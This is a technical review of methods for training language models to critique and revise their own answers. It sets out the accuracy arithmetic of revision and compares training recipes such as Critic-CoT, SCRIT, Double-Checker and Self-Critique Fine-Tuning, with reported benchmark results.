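# Training language models to critique their own outputs: balancing critiques that correct with critiques that confirm

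## What a self-critique is and how its errors are counted

A large language model is a program that generates text. Its answers to questions in mathematics, programming or general knowledge are often right, but sometimes they are fluent and wrong. One family of methods tries to catch the wrong answers by running the model again on its own output. The model reads the question and its answer, writes an assessment called a self-critique, and revises the answer if the assessment calls for it. In this second role, the model is called the critic. A critic can make two kinds of error. It can accept a wrong answer, or it can lead the model to abandon a right one. Training that strongly discourages one kind of error can easily produce more of the other.

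### Answer, critique, revision

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a 2024 survey (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues), divides self-correction into three stages: a first answer, feedback on it, and a refined answer. Some systems skip the written feedback and go straight to a new answer. Researchers call self-correction intrinsic when the feedback comes from the model alone, without a search engine, calculator or answer key.

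*Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths word problems. Heather buys two packs of four razors. Each pack normally costs $4, but the second is free, and she has a $2 coupon. What does each razor cost? Google's PaLM 2 model counted both packs at $4, subtracted the coupon to get $6, and divided by eight razors to get 75 cents. When prompted to critique this answer, the same model noted that the second pack was free, divided $2 by eight razors to get 25 cents, and judged the answer incorrect.

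That critique contains a verdict (the answer is wrong), a located error (the charge for the free pack) and a proposed fix (25 cents). A critique can get some of these right and others wrong. Li (2025), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, treats detecting an error, locating it and correcting it as separate abilities, and failed revisions support this distinction. *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of reasoning in materials science, classified the wrong answers that stayed wrong after self-correction. In 56.1% of them the model repeated its answer, in 28.1% it produced a different wrong answer, and in 9.8% it misidentified the problem during review. Many evaluations score only the verdict, as Luo and colleagues did, though a critic can reach a right verdict for a bad reason.

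### The four outcomes

An answer is right or wrong, and the critic upholds it or faults it.

| | Critic upholds the answer | Critic faults the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | Right upheld | Right faulted |
| Answer is wrong | Wrong approved | Wrong caught |

A confirming critique correctly upholds a right answer, and a corrective critique finds the error in a wrong answer and leads to a right one. Over-critiquing means faulting right answers or, more broadly, reporting flaws that do not exist. Under-critiquing means approving wrong answers or missing real flaws. A critic can do both at once, for instance by faulting a wrong answer for an invented flaw while missing the real error. A count based only on verdicts would record that case as "wrong caught".

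Over-critiquing can look reasonable. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had to work out what Terry spends on yogurt in 30 days if he eats two a day and four cost $5. It correctly answered $75. When told to review its answer and find problems with it, the model said it had made a mistake, multiplied the daily cost of $2.50 by 15 instead of 30, and changed its answer to $37.50. In another example, the model apologised for a mistake in a correct calculation about sheep, but repeated the same arithmetic and got 260 again, so the false critique did no harm.

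The number of verdicts a critic gives differs from the number of answers that change. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) relates the two by multiplying probabilities. The chance that a right answer ends up wrong is the chance that something triggers a revision times the chance that the revision damages the answer. Likewise, the chance that a wrong answer ends up right is the chance of a trigger times the chance of a successful repair. A critic with excellent verdicts can therefore contribute little if the model cannot act on them. The chance of damage also depends on the form of the question. Almost any change to a correct open-ended answer makes it wrong, whereas a random second guess on a multiple-choice question will sometimes pick the right option again.

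### What revision does to accuracy

Let A be the accuracy of the first answers, h the chance that revision spoils a right answer, and g the chance that revision fixes a wrong one. After revision,

new accuracy = A(1 − h) + (1 − A)g.

The first term counts the right answers that stay right after revision, and the second counts the wrong answers that revision corrects. Suppose that 60 of 100 first answers are right and g is 20%. With the critic's help, the model corrects 8 of the 40 wrong answers. If h is 5%, revision also makes 3 of the 60 right answers wrong, leaving 65 right in total. If h is 15%, it makes 9 wrong, leaving 59, one fewer than before revision.

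Subtracting A from the formula gives the change in accuracy, (1 − A)g − Ah. Revision breaks even when this is zero, that is, when

h = g(1 − A)/A.

At 60% accuracy and g = 20%, the break-even h is 13.3%. At 90% accuracy, (1 − A)/A is one ninth, so a critic breaks even when it spoils right answers at one ninth of the rate at which it fixes wrong ones, because there are nine right answers it could spoil for each wrong one it could fix.

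| First-answer accuracy A | Largest h that breaks even, as a share of g | The same when g = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 60% | 2/3 | 13.3% |
| 75% | 1/3 | 6.7% |
| 90% | 1/9 | 2.2% |
| 95% | 1/19 | 1.1% |

The distinction between keeping right answers and repairing wrong ones goes back at least to *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024). Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derives the break-even line and shows that at 95% accuracy, a critic that spoils more than one in 19 right answers lowers accuracy even if it fixes every error. The formula is an accounting identity, so it holds exactly for any set of questions with recorded answers from before and after the critique. It is less reliable for predicting results on a new set. Reitich found that rates pooled over easy and hard arithmetic problems predicted results poorly when the mix of difficulty changed, and that estimating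 the rates separately for each level of difficulty roughly halved the average prediction error.

Two results from Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, show how much starting accuracy matters. Both used models from Meta's Llama 3.1 family, and in both, revision fixed 35.0% of the wrong answers. The 70-billion-parameter model was right on 89% of the questions in BoolQ, a yes/no reading test. It spoiled only 5.4% of its right answers, but this was above the break-even rate of 4.2%, so its accuracy fell by 1.1 points. The 8-billion-parameter model spoiled 19.1% of its right answers on GSM8K, but its accuracy rose by 25.5 points. It started with 230 right answers out of 1,319 and fixed 381 wrong ones, so its accuracy would have risen even if it had spoiled all 230.

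That second gain is somewhat suspect because the starting accuracy of 17.4% is far below what Meta reported for this model on GSM8K (above 80%). Many first answers were probably cut off or in a format the scoring program could not read. *The Calibration Floor* warns that a second pass that fixes an answer's format can be mistaken for one that corrects its content.

A net change at or near zero is also ambiguous. Zhang checked the paired records of two models on GSM8K. OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers before and after critique because its critic never changed an answer. Phi-4-reasoning-plus went from 1,220 right answers to 1,216, but it had fixed 27 wrong answers and spoiled 31 right ones. Someone trying to improve the critic would treat these two models differently, but accuracy alone does not distinguish them.

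The break-even condition also becomes harder to meet as models improve, and g may fall at the same time. Li found that a weaker model fixed 26.8% of its own errors and a stronger one only 16.7%. Li's "error depth hypothesis" is that the errors a strong model still makes are deeper. *MatSciBench* found the pattern expected from the formula within a single test. Across five models, self-correction worsened 342 answers and improved 233, and it lowered accuracy by 2.6% on easy questions and 1.1% on hard ones. For 69.6% of the worsened answers, the critique had reported a problem where there was none.

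### The 2023 result and what has changed since

In 2023, Huang and colleagues set out to check the large gains from self-correction that several papers had reported. They used GSM8K, CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and 100 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts. The model answered, reviewed its answer and produced feedback, then answered again given that feedback, for up to two rounds. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 on the full test sets for the first two benchmarks and, to save money, tested the other models on samples of 200 questions.

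The earlier gains depended on an answer key. Those experiments stopped revision as soon as the answer was correct, so the model never revised a right answer and h was zero by design. Under that rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, but it fell when the key was removed.

| Model and test | First answer | After one round | After two rounds |
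|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama 2 (70B), GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

The formula gives the minimum number of right answers a model must have spoiled. GPT-3.5 dropped from 75.8% to 38.1% in one round, so it must have spoiled at least about half of its right answers. For GPT-4 on GSM8K, Reitich works out the possible range. The model went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183, and only 9 were wrong to begin with, so it fixed between 0 and 9 answers and spoiled between 8 and 17. These ranges can't be narrowed further from the published totals.

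Part of the trouble was the instruction, since "Find problems with your answer" implies that there are some. Huang and colleagues tried more neutral wordings on GPT-4-Turbo, and the losses shrank. When the model was asked to verify whether its answer was correct and explain, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 91.5% to 91.0%. No wording produced a gain, however, which they attributed to the models' inability to properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

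Huang and colleagues raised two further objections that still apply to any claim of success. First, critique and revision require extra model calls, which could instead produce several independent answers for a majority vote. When copies of GPT-3.5 critiqued one another in a debate, they scored 83.0% on GSM8K using nine responses, while a majority vote over nine answers scored 88.2%. Second, some reported gains came from a weak first prompt. In one writing task, the instruction to use every listed word appeared only at the feedback stage. When Huang and colleagues moved it into the original request, first drafts covered 81.8% of the words, and self-correction lowered coverage to 75.1%.

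The models in that study are long out of date, and its title is no longer true in general. Zhang's 2026 survey of 29 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) found that a second pass lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test. These were 20 of 28 on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, a test of causal inference. The second pass helped in many of the others, sometimes by a lot. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, which compared prompted, tool-assisted and fine-tuned methods, also found that self-correction can improve accuracy.

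Other recent results are closer to the earlier findings. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, gave people and models the same two-pass task. On multiple-choice maths questions, the human average rose from 83.0% to 88.0%. Only one of the five models improved, DeepSeek-R1, which went from 94.8% to 95.3%. When guessing the star rating of a film review, all five models did worse on the second pass. Two newer OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, followed the same pattern.

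### Why a model might see an error it could not avoid

Huang and colleagues asked why a model that can correct its answer does not give the correct one to start with. The usual reply is that recognising errors is easier than avoiding them, which Kamoi and colleagues identify as the hypothesis behind much of this research. A model writing an answer has to produce each step before the later steps exist, while a critic has the whole answer and can substitute the result back into the question to check whether it fits.

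The razor problem suggests how this could work. Luo and colleagues sampled many answers to each question and found that PaLM 2 gave the right price for the razors almost as often as its most common wrong one (0.93 times as often). The model could solve the problem but did so only some of the time, and a second look might catch this sort of error.

A model may miss an error that comes from a false belief because it still holds that belief when it critiques its answer. Luo and colleagues offer this hypothesis to explain why larger PaLM 2 models were better at judging their own answers to maths problems but not to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, models of every size did about as well as random guessing. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tests whether a model lacks the knowledge to correct an error or fails to use it, by placing the same error either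 in the user's message or in the model's own output. A model that corrects the error only in the user's message has the knowledge but fails to use it on its own output.

Tao and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that a model rereading its own answer receives no new information about the truth, so its revision is just another draw from the same distribution. This fits their data, but the same reasoning would imply that writing out intermediate steps before answering doesn't help, since that also adds no outside information. Doing so makes models considerably more accurate, because extra computation can help them work out what they already had the means to solve. Models also have some ability, though a poor one, to pick out their own correct answers. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, GPT-5.4-mini made eight attempts at each of 86 competition maths problems. At least one attempt was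 right on 54.7% of the problems, and the model picked out a right one on 41.9%. This was 36% of the improvement over a single attempt that a perfect judge would have achieved.

### Why researchers turned to training, and how it works

Rewording the prompt mostly makes a critic more or less willing to object. Zhang gave 11 models five different revision instructions for the same BoolQ answers, and average accuracy fell under all five. The neutral wording reduced accuracy the least. Compared with it, the more forceful wordings led to more additional right answers being made wrong than wrong answers being corrected. The critic lacked discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong. Kamoi and colleagues reached a similar view from the literature, identifying feedback as the bottleneck. They found no convincing success from prompting alone on general tasks, but concluded that fine-tuning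 on large amounts of data did make self-correction work. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* that a critique written while the model is in use improves one answer and leaves the model unchanged, whereas training changes how it behaves from then on.

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect examples that each pair a question and answer with a good critique of the answer, then adjust the model's weights (its internal numbers) to make those critiques more probable. The model learns to imitate the critiques, including how often they find fault.

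Good critiques are expensive to write by hand, so developers can use rejection sampling to collect them from a model. For each question with a known answer, the model produces several critiques and revisions, and a program compares each final answer with the reference. The developers discard the attempts that fail and use the rest for fine-tuning. The reference answers are needed only during training. Because the filter checks the final answer and not the reasoning, a confused critique can still pass if the revision happens to reach the right answer.

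Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts instead of fixed examples. A program gives each attempt a reward, such as 1 if the verdict or final answer matches the reference and 0 if not. Training then makes attempts with high rewards more likely and those with low rewards less likely, so the model learns from its current mistakes as well as its successes.

A common version is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model makes a group of attempts at one question. GRPO scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. If right attempts earn 1, wrong ones earn 0, and two of eight are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.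 Training then raises the probability of the tokens in attempts with positive scores and lowers it for those with negative scores. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

Reinforcement learning can change how a model checks its own work even when nobody asks for a critique. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) measured how often a model wrote "Wait", a common sign of reconsidering, after partial solutions with and without a planted error. Training raised the rate from 47.1% to 73.7% where there was an error, and from 19.9% to 25.4% where there was none. The model became better at distinguishing the two cases, but also more likely to reconsider in both. Rewarding a critic for correct verdicts can have the opposite effect and make it more likely to approve answers. If 90% of the answers it sees during training are right,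 it can earn 90% of the available reward by approving all of them.

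## Building the training data: Critique Fine-Tuning, SCRIT and Double-Checker

A critic trained by supervised fine-tuning learns the mix of verdicts and the mistakes in its examples, so its quality depends heavily on who writes the critiques and which ones the developers keep.

*Critic-CoT* (Zheng, Lou and colleagues, 2024) keeps both successful corrections and successful confirmations in its training data. A critic checks a solution step by step and, if it marks a step as wrong, rewrites the solution from there. Rejection sampling then filters the critiques.

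| First answer | Critique | Revised answer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Finds no error | None | Discard |
| Wrong | Finds an error | Wrong | Discard |
| Wrong | Finds an error | Right | Keep as a corrective critique |
| Right | Finds no error | None | Keep as a confirming critique |
| Right | Finds an error | Not considered | Discard |

If a critique fails, the critic tries again, up to 16 times. OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo wrote the first batch of critiques. Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, fine-tuned on that batch, then critiqued its own solutions, and GPT-4-Turbo took over when Llama kept failing. The final critic was trained on both batches.

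This rule determines which critiques are acceptable, but not how many of each kind end up in the data. For MATH, a set of competition problems, the first batch had 1,606 right solutions and 69,775 wrong ones. A critic trained on this batch alone caught 93.7% of the wrong answers in a 500-problem test, but 35.4% of the answers it faulted were right. Revision lowered accuracy from 53.2% to 41.2%. The second batch was much more even, with 51,618 right solutions and 65,456 wrong ones. A critic trained on that batch alone caught only 45.8% of the wrong answers, and revision raised accuracy from 57.2% to 57.4%. The batches also differed in who wrote the solutions and critiques, so the mix may not fully explain these results. Later work on Self-Critique Fine-Tuning varied the mix deliberately.

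### Critiques from a stronger model

Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, used a simpler method with no filter. They took 50,000 questions and answers from WebInstruct, a collection from educational websites that is about two-thirds maths. Language models had extracted and polished the answers, but nobody had checked them. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o each question with its answer, described as a student's, and asked it to explain briefly whether the answer was correct and to finish with "right" or "wrong". They then trained a smaller model to write the same critiques by maximising log P(c | x, y), where x is the question, y the answer and c the critique.

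The share of confirming critiques in the data was the share of answers GPT-4o approved, about 56%. GPT-4o may have approved too many, since Wang and colleagues also describe more than half of the answers in this sample as wrong. When they read 50 of the critiques, they found mistakes in roughly 20%. In one, GPT-4o approved the wrong roots for a quadratic equation and made the numbers fit by multiplying √213 by an unexplained √19.67. In another, it faulted a sound explanation, saying it "could be clarified further".

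The fine-tuned model answers questions without writing critiques, so any benefit has to appear in its first answer. Wang and colleagues also tried having the model critique and redo its work, but this mostly lowered accuracy. On MATH, with the same low level of randomness in sampling, 78.8% of direct answers were right, compared with 77.2% when the model critiqued its work within the same response and 77.9% when it wrote a separate critique and had up to eight attempts. When asked how many pairings Chandra can make from four bowls and four glasses, the model once answered 1 and approved its answer. Another time it correctly answered 16, then faulted its own reasoning.

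### Critiquing with a correct solution in view

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, wanted a model to learn from its own critiques, without a stronger teacher. They call their method SCRIT and applied it to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. When this model saw only a problem and a solution, it often approved wrong solutions, which they call "rubber-stamping". SCRIT therefore shows it a correct solution to the same problem while it writes the training critiques:

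1. Seven other models solve a large set of maths problems. The developers keep only problems with at least one right and one wrong solution, which gave 665,000 pairs of a problem and a solution, half of them right.
2. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct receives a solution to critique and a different, correct solution as a reference. It first analyses the reference for key concepts and likely pitfalls. It then checks the other solution step by step, stopping at the first error, and gives its verdict. Finally it writes a corrected solution.
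3. The same model, now without the reference, judges the corrected solution. The critique stays in the data only if the model finds no error in the correction.
4. Fine-tuning uses the problem, the solution and the critique, but leaves out the reference, so the trained critic can work without one.

The check in step 3 targets critiques that approve every step and then reject the final answer because it differs from the reference. Of the pairs, 342,000 (51.4%) passed. The pass rate was 91.8% for GSM8K problems and 27.1% for olympiad problems, so the remaining data is skewed towards easier problems. Tang and colleagues took 170,000 examples from the pairs that passed, half with right solutions and half with wrong ones.

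This check has two weaknesses. Its judge is the same model without a reference, the setup that produced the rubber-stamping. The check also covers only the corrected solution, so a critique could fault a sound step in a correct solution, rewrite it in another valid way, and still pass. SCRIT also relies on some outside help. A specialised maths model supplied the known answers, and a second model scored its solutions. A human check of 100 problems found about 85% of those answers correct.

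Tang and colleagues tested several of these choices on sets of 10,000 examples. They measured how often the critic's correction reached the right answer and how well the critic located errors. The second measure is an F1 score, here the harmonic mean of accuracy on right solutions and accuracy on wrong ones, so a critic can't score well by approving everything or faulting everything.

| Training data | Correction accuracy | Error-location F1 |
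|---|---|---|
| Half right solutions, with the check | 56.8% | 40.2% |
| Half right solutions, without the check | 56.0% | 37.2% |
| 75% right solutions, with the check | 55.1% | 38.1% |
| 25% right solutions, with the check | 56.6% | 41.0% |

An excess of right solutions seems to hurt more than an excess of wrong ones, but the differences are small. Taking all the solutions from a single model, which should matter little, moved these scores by up to a point. Using the reference solution made a clearer difference. With 170,000 examples, critics trained on critiques written with a reference solution scored 58.3% and 45.1%, while critics trained on critiques of the same solutions written without one scored 55.1% and 38.7%. Planting errors in right solutions worked even worse, lowering correction accuracy to 49.0%, apparently because the planted errors were simple and repetitive.

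The main test was RealCritic, in which a model critiques a given solution and then has to reach the right answer. It covers eight maths and science benchmarks.

| Solutions to critique | Before SCRIT | After SCRIT | OpenAI's o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately wrong | 39.7% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Balanced mix | 57.7% | 62.1% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's own | 61.7% | 62.9% | 65.8% |

SCRIT's gain was large on wrong solutions but small in self-critique. Most of the 1.2-point gain in self-critique came from one benchmark, MMLU-STEM, where accuracy rose from 59.6% to 67.5%. Accuracy fell slightly on two others. Results on the balanced mix give a rough estimate of accuracy on right solutions. If half of the mix was right and the wrong half was about as hard as the deliberately wrong set, accuracy on the right half fell from 75.7% to 74.2%. In that case, SCRIT taught the model to correct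 more errors but not to leave more right answers alone.

### Telling the teacher whether the answer is right

In *Double-Checker*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models weren't good critics of their own solutions, even though they write a long chain of thought before answering and often seem to check themselves along the way. The researchers asked two models that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its R1 model to critique their own solutions to AIME 2024, a US maths competition with 30 problems. The 7-billion-parameter model never produced an informative critique, and the 32-billion-parameter model did so in 8.5% of cases.

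To make training data, the researchers had two teacher models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, solve problems with known answers. The teacher then critiqued the solution under a prompt stating either that it was right or that it was wrong. Both prompts instructed the teacher not to reveal that it had this information. Each critique contained an analysis, suggestions for improvement, and an overall judgement of "correct" or "incorrect".

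If the answer was wrong, the teacher used the critique to write a new solution, and Xu and colleagues kept the example only if the new answer was right. A right answer needed no new solution, so they added a fixed text in which the model notes that it already has the right answer and repeats it. Both kinds of example then consisted of a critique, some reasoning and a summary with the answer. The prompt for right answers still asked for suggestions for improvement, which could encourage a critic to look for flaws where there are none.

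To balance critiques that correct with critiques that confirm, Double-Checker dropped correctly solved questions from three of its four sources. The final set had only 1,730 examples, 861 of which were ordinary worked solutions without critiques. These helped the model keep its ability to answer directly. Without them, the smaller model's average score fell from 61.9% to 52.8%.

In use, the model answers the question and then critiques the summary of its answer. If the critique ends in "correct", the process stops and returns that answer. Otherwise the model writes a new solution and critiques that one. The smaller model was limited to three rounds and the larger model to one. A model that reaches the limit returns its latest solution without critiquing it.

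Xu and colleagues compared Double-Checker with the original models and with models given ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions. They tested them on four maths benchmarks and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model and tests | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | Double-Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, all five | 51.1% | 53.9% | 61.9% |
| 7B, maths only | 58.7% | 61.4% | 66.3% |
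| 32B, all five | 64.3% | 71.6% | 75.4% |
| 32B, maths only | 67.8% | 73.5% | 77.6% |

The maths results are a safer guide than GPQA, where the original 7B model scored 20.7%. Guessing among four options would be expected to score 25%, so many of the model's answers were probably unfinished or unreadable to the scoring program. Its rise to 44.4% may partly reflect a second pass that produced a readable answer. On maths alone, the 7B model's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning shrinks from 8.0 points to 4.9, which is still substantial. These are net figures, so they don't show how many right answers the revisions made wrong.

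### How the recipes compare

| | Critic-CoT | Critique Fine-Tuning | SCRIT | Double-Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the critiques | GPT-4-Turbo, then mostly the model itself | GPT-4o | The model itself, with a reference solution | DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, told the verdict |
| Whose answers they critique | Other models', then its own | Unchecked answers from the web | Seven other models' | The teachers' own |
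| How confirming critiques enter | When the critic upholds a right answer | When GPT-4o approves an answer | From right solutions, half of the set | From right answers, with padding |
| What removes bad critiques | Comparison with the known answer | Nothing | The model's own check of the correction | Comparison of the revised answer with the known one |
| Does the trained model critique in use? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

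Confirming critiques are harder to filter than corrective ones because they don't produce a new answer that a program can check. The program can check only the verdict, and Double-Checker sets even that in advance by telling the teacher what to conclude. The explanation can still be empty or praise a wrong step. For Critic-CoT, Zheng and colleagues had people read 100 critiques of right answers from each of two datasets, and all of those for GSM8K and 92% of those for MATH were valid. Critiques of wrong answers did somewhat worse, at 86% and 85%. They were usually good enough to reach the right answer but not always accurate about where the error was or why. These results are reassuring for Critic-CoT, though its answers were mostly short maths solutions in which a reader can check every step.

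Only Critic-CoT's second batch trains a critic on its own answers, though this also seems the natural choice for self-critique. SCRIT and Double-Checker train on other models' answers, so the skill has to carry over to the model's own mistakes. SCRIT's small gain on its own solutions suggests that it may carry over poorly, but Double-Checker's results are more encouraging.

### Does learning to critique improve first answers?

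Wang and colleagues' main claim is that a model might become better at solving problems by learning to critique solutions, even if it never writes a critique in use. They fine-tuned three 7-billion-parameter models to critique solutions and tested them on six maths benchmarks. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on WebInstruct's original answers, on answers that GPT-4o had approved, and on answers that GPT-4o had written itself. The table gives the best of these three baselines for each model.

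| Model | Before fine-tuning | Best ordinary fine-tuning | Critique Fine-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3% | 24.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4% | 38.2% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8% | 50.4% | 57.1% |

Wang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-7B to test whether critiques help because they are longer than answers or carry more of GPT-4o's knowledge. Training on critiques matched in length to ordinary training answers still gave 55.2%. Critiques by the weaker GPT-4o-mini gave 52.0%, slightly more than the 50.4% from full solutions by GPT-4o. Critiques of the model's own answers, instead of answers from the web, gave 55.1%.

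Part of the advantage may come from the harm that ordinary fine-tuning does. Qwen2.5-7B scored 85.4% on GSM8K before any fine-tuning, 77.4% after learning from GPT-4o's solutions and 88.8% after learning from its critiques. Imitating solutions may have disrupted an approach that already worked well, while learning from critiques preserved it. This can't explain the whole advantage, because Critique Fine-Tuning also beat the original models by 7 to 19 points on average.

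Critic-CoT's first answers improved too, from 50.4% to 57.6% on MATH, but its training data included corrected solutions as well as critiques. When Zheng and colleagues trained on each separately, critiques alone gave 52.8% and corrections alone gave 55.4%. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from practice at finishing solutions correctly. Fine-tuning on GPT-4-Turbo's own solutions gave only 48.0%, but that set had one solution per problem, so it was much smaller than the critique data.

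Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, Double-Checker improved the 32B model's first answers on AIME 2024 but made little difference to the 7B model's. The 7B model scored 57.3% before any revision, against 57.1% after ordinary fine-tuning, and nearly all of its improvement came from the later rounds. The 32B model scored 77.7% on its first answers, against 74.6% after ordinary fine-tuning, and revision added only another 2.1 points.

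Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-Coder*, asked the same question about reinforcement learning. They trained two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models to write programs, with a reward equal to the share of tests each program passed. In a second version, they turned 20% of the problems into critique tasks, in which the model judged whether a finished program was correct and earned a reward if its judgment matched the label. The label was "correct" for any program that passed more than 80% of its tests, so some programs with that label had bugs.

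Both versions used the same set of problems, so the critique tasks replaced ordinary practice instead of adding to it. The smaller model scored 59.0% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, compared with 56.6% for reinforcement learning without critiques and 54.2% before training. Ruan and colleagues also used LiveCodeBench to choose which version of the model to keep, so the score is probably somewhat inflated. They found that models did best when 20% of the tasks were critiques, and that training only on critiques made models worse at producing complete programs.

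Critique Fine-Tuning reports the opposite result on mixing. Wang and colleagues found that adding 50,000 good solutions to their critiques lowered the average from 57.1% to 54.8%. The two results may be compatible, because the ordinary practice in Critique-Coder consists of the model's own attempts, rewarded when they work, which seems a much better use of training than imitating someone else's solutions.

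Two studies from 2026 extend the question to agents, models that take many actions in a row with tools or websites. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) makes the cleanest comparison. In its method, CAFT, an agent attempts tasks and an expert model labels each action as right or wrong. For each wrong action, the expert writes a critique and a better action. The agent then learns from its own record, which still includes the mistakes. The expert writes no confirming critiques for the right actions, which the agent learns to repeat at a tenth of the weight.

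Zeng and colleagues kept the attempts and the expert's notes fixed and varied only what the agent learned to write after a mistake. They tested four agents on customer service and online shopping, for eight comparisons. Agents trained only on critiques beat those trained only on corrected actions in all eight, by 5.0 points on average. Much of that advantage comes from one comparison, in which NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano 4B scored 54.8% on shopping with critiques and 37.1% with corrected actions. Without it, the average advantage is about 3 points. Critiques probably also gave the agents more text to learn from, since an explanation tends to be longer than a single action, and Zeng's team, unlike Wang's, didn't equalise length.

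In two of the eight cases the expert, Google's Gemma 4 31B, was also the student. Training on its own critiques and corrections raised its success rate from 65.1% to 69.4% on customer service and from 53.1% to 61.0% on shopping. But the expert could see the reference actions and the scoring criteria, much as SCRIT's critic had a reference solution. When Zeng and colleagues withheld this information from the expert that taught the three smaller agents, those agents' success rate on customer service fell by 7.5 points on average.

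Light, Cui and colleagues (2026) used no expert in *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*. Their agent, Qwen3.5-4B, tries to fix a software problem and then explains what it got right or wrong. Training directly raises the probability of the explanation, but not of the actions. The data includes explanations of successful attempts as well as failed ones, so it contains something like confirming critiques. After one passing attempt, for example, the model explained why it had been right to clear a list at a particular point in the program.

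Light and colleagues compared this with GRPO, starting from the same model and using the same 767 problems. The model sometimes solved and sometimes failed each of these problems, which makes them the kind GRPO can learn from. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the original model solved 44.2%. It solved 49.2% after 20 rounds of training on explanations and 48.0% after 40 rounds of GRPO. The difference is six problems, so training on explanations seems to have worked about as well as GRPO in much less training time. The gap was wider for a larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, which solved 58.8% with explanations and 55.8% with GRPO. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, the paper gives two figures for the explanation-trained model, 26.8% and 29.0%, both above GRPO's 25.3%.

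The reason explaining an attempt should improve the next one is less clear. Light and colleagues suggest that predicting an explanation changes how the model represents the actions it describes. Their evidence comes from old attempts in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra labeled individual steps as correct or incorrect. After training on explanations, 32.4% of the correct steps had become more probable, compared with 21.2% of the incorrect ones. After GRPO, the two figures were nearly equal. Hiding the final test result from the model left its score at 49.2%, so the explanations didn't depend on an official verdict, perhaps because the agent had already run its own tests. No filter removed bad explanations, and Light and colleagues warn that this kind of training can reinforce mistaken ones.

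## Self-Critique Fine-Tuning: varying the share of confirming critiques

Wang and colleagues found that Critique Fine-Tuning left their model bad at critiquing its own work. A different team, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), addressed this problem in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* with Self-Critique Fine-Tuning (SCFT), which trains a model on critiques it wrote itself. They also tested how many confirming critiques the training data should contain, and concluded that the best mix is one for every two corrective critiques. The evidence for that ratio is weak.

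SCFT is meant to reduce "superficial reflection". Reasoning models often interrupt themselves with phrases such as "let me double-check", and many of these interruptions don't improve the answer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced the idea in *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, where they examined responses from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B before any reinforcement learning. Sometimes the model confirmed a right answer or corrected a wrong one. They called its reflection superficial when it introduced an error into a right answer or kept rechecking without reaching a valid one.

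### Training on the model's own critiques

SCFT builds its data in three steps:

1. The model solves a maths problem with a known answer.
2. The same model reads the problem and its solution and writes a critique. If it thinks the solution is wrong, it explains why and gives a better one.
3. Rejection sampling removes critiques that don't end in the known answer.

Each remaining critique is corrective if the first solution was wrong and confirming if it was right. Fine-tuning then uses the same objective as Critique Fine-Tuning.

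One of the published training examples shows that a critique can pass this filter by fixing an error without identifying it. In the problem, a tangent AB and a line ACD run from a point A to a circle. AC and AB are in the ratio 2:3, and triangle ABC has an area of 20. The question asks for the area of triangle CBD. The model correctly worked out that AC is four fifths of CD, but then multiplied 20 by 4/5 instead of dividing, and answered 16. Its critique redid the calculation and got the correct answer, 25, but explained that the first solution had misread the ratio as 4/5 when it was really 4:5, which is the same ratio.

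The filter is equally lenient when the original answer is right. It would count a critique as confirming even if the critique faulted a correct step, reworked it and reached the same answer, whereas Critic-CoT would have discarded that critique.

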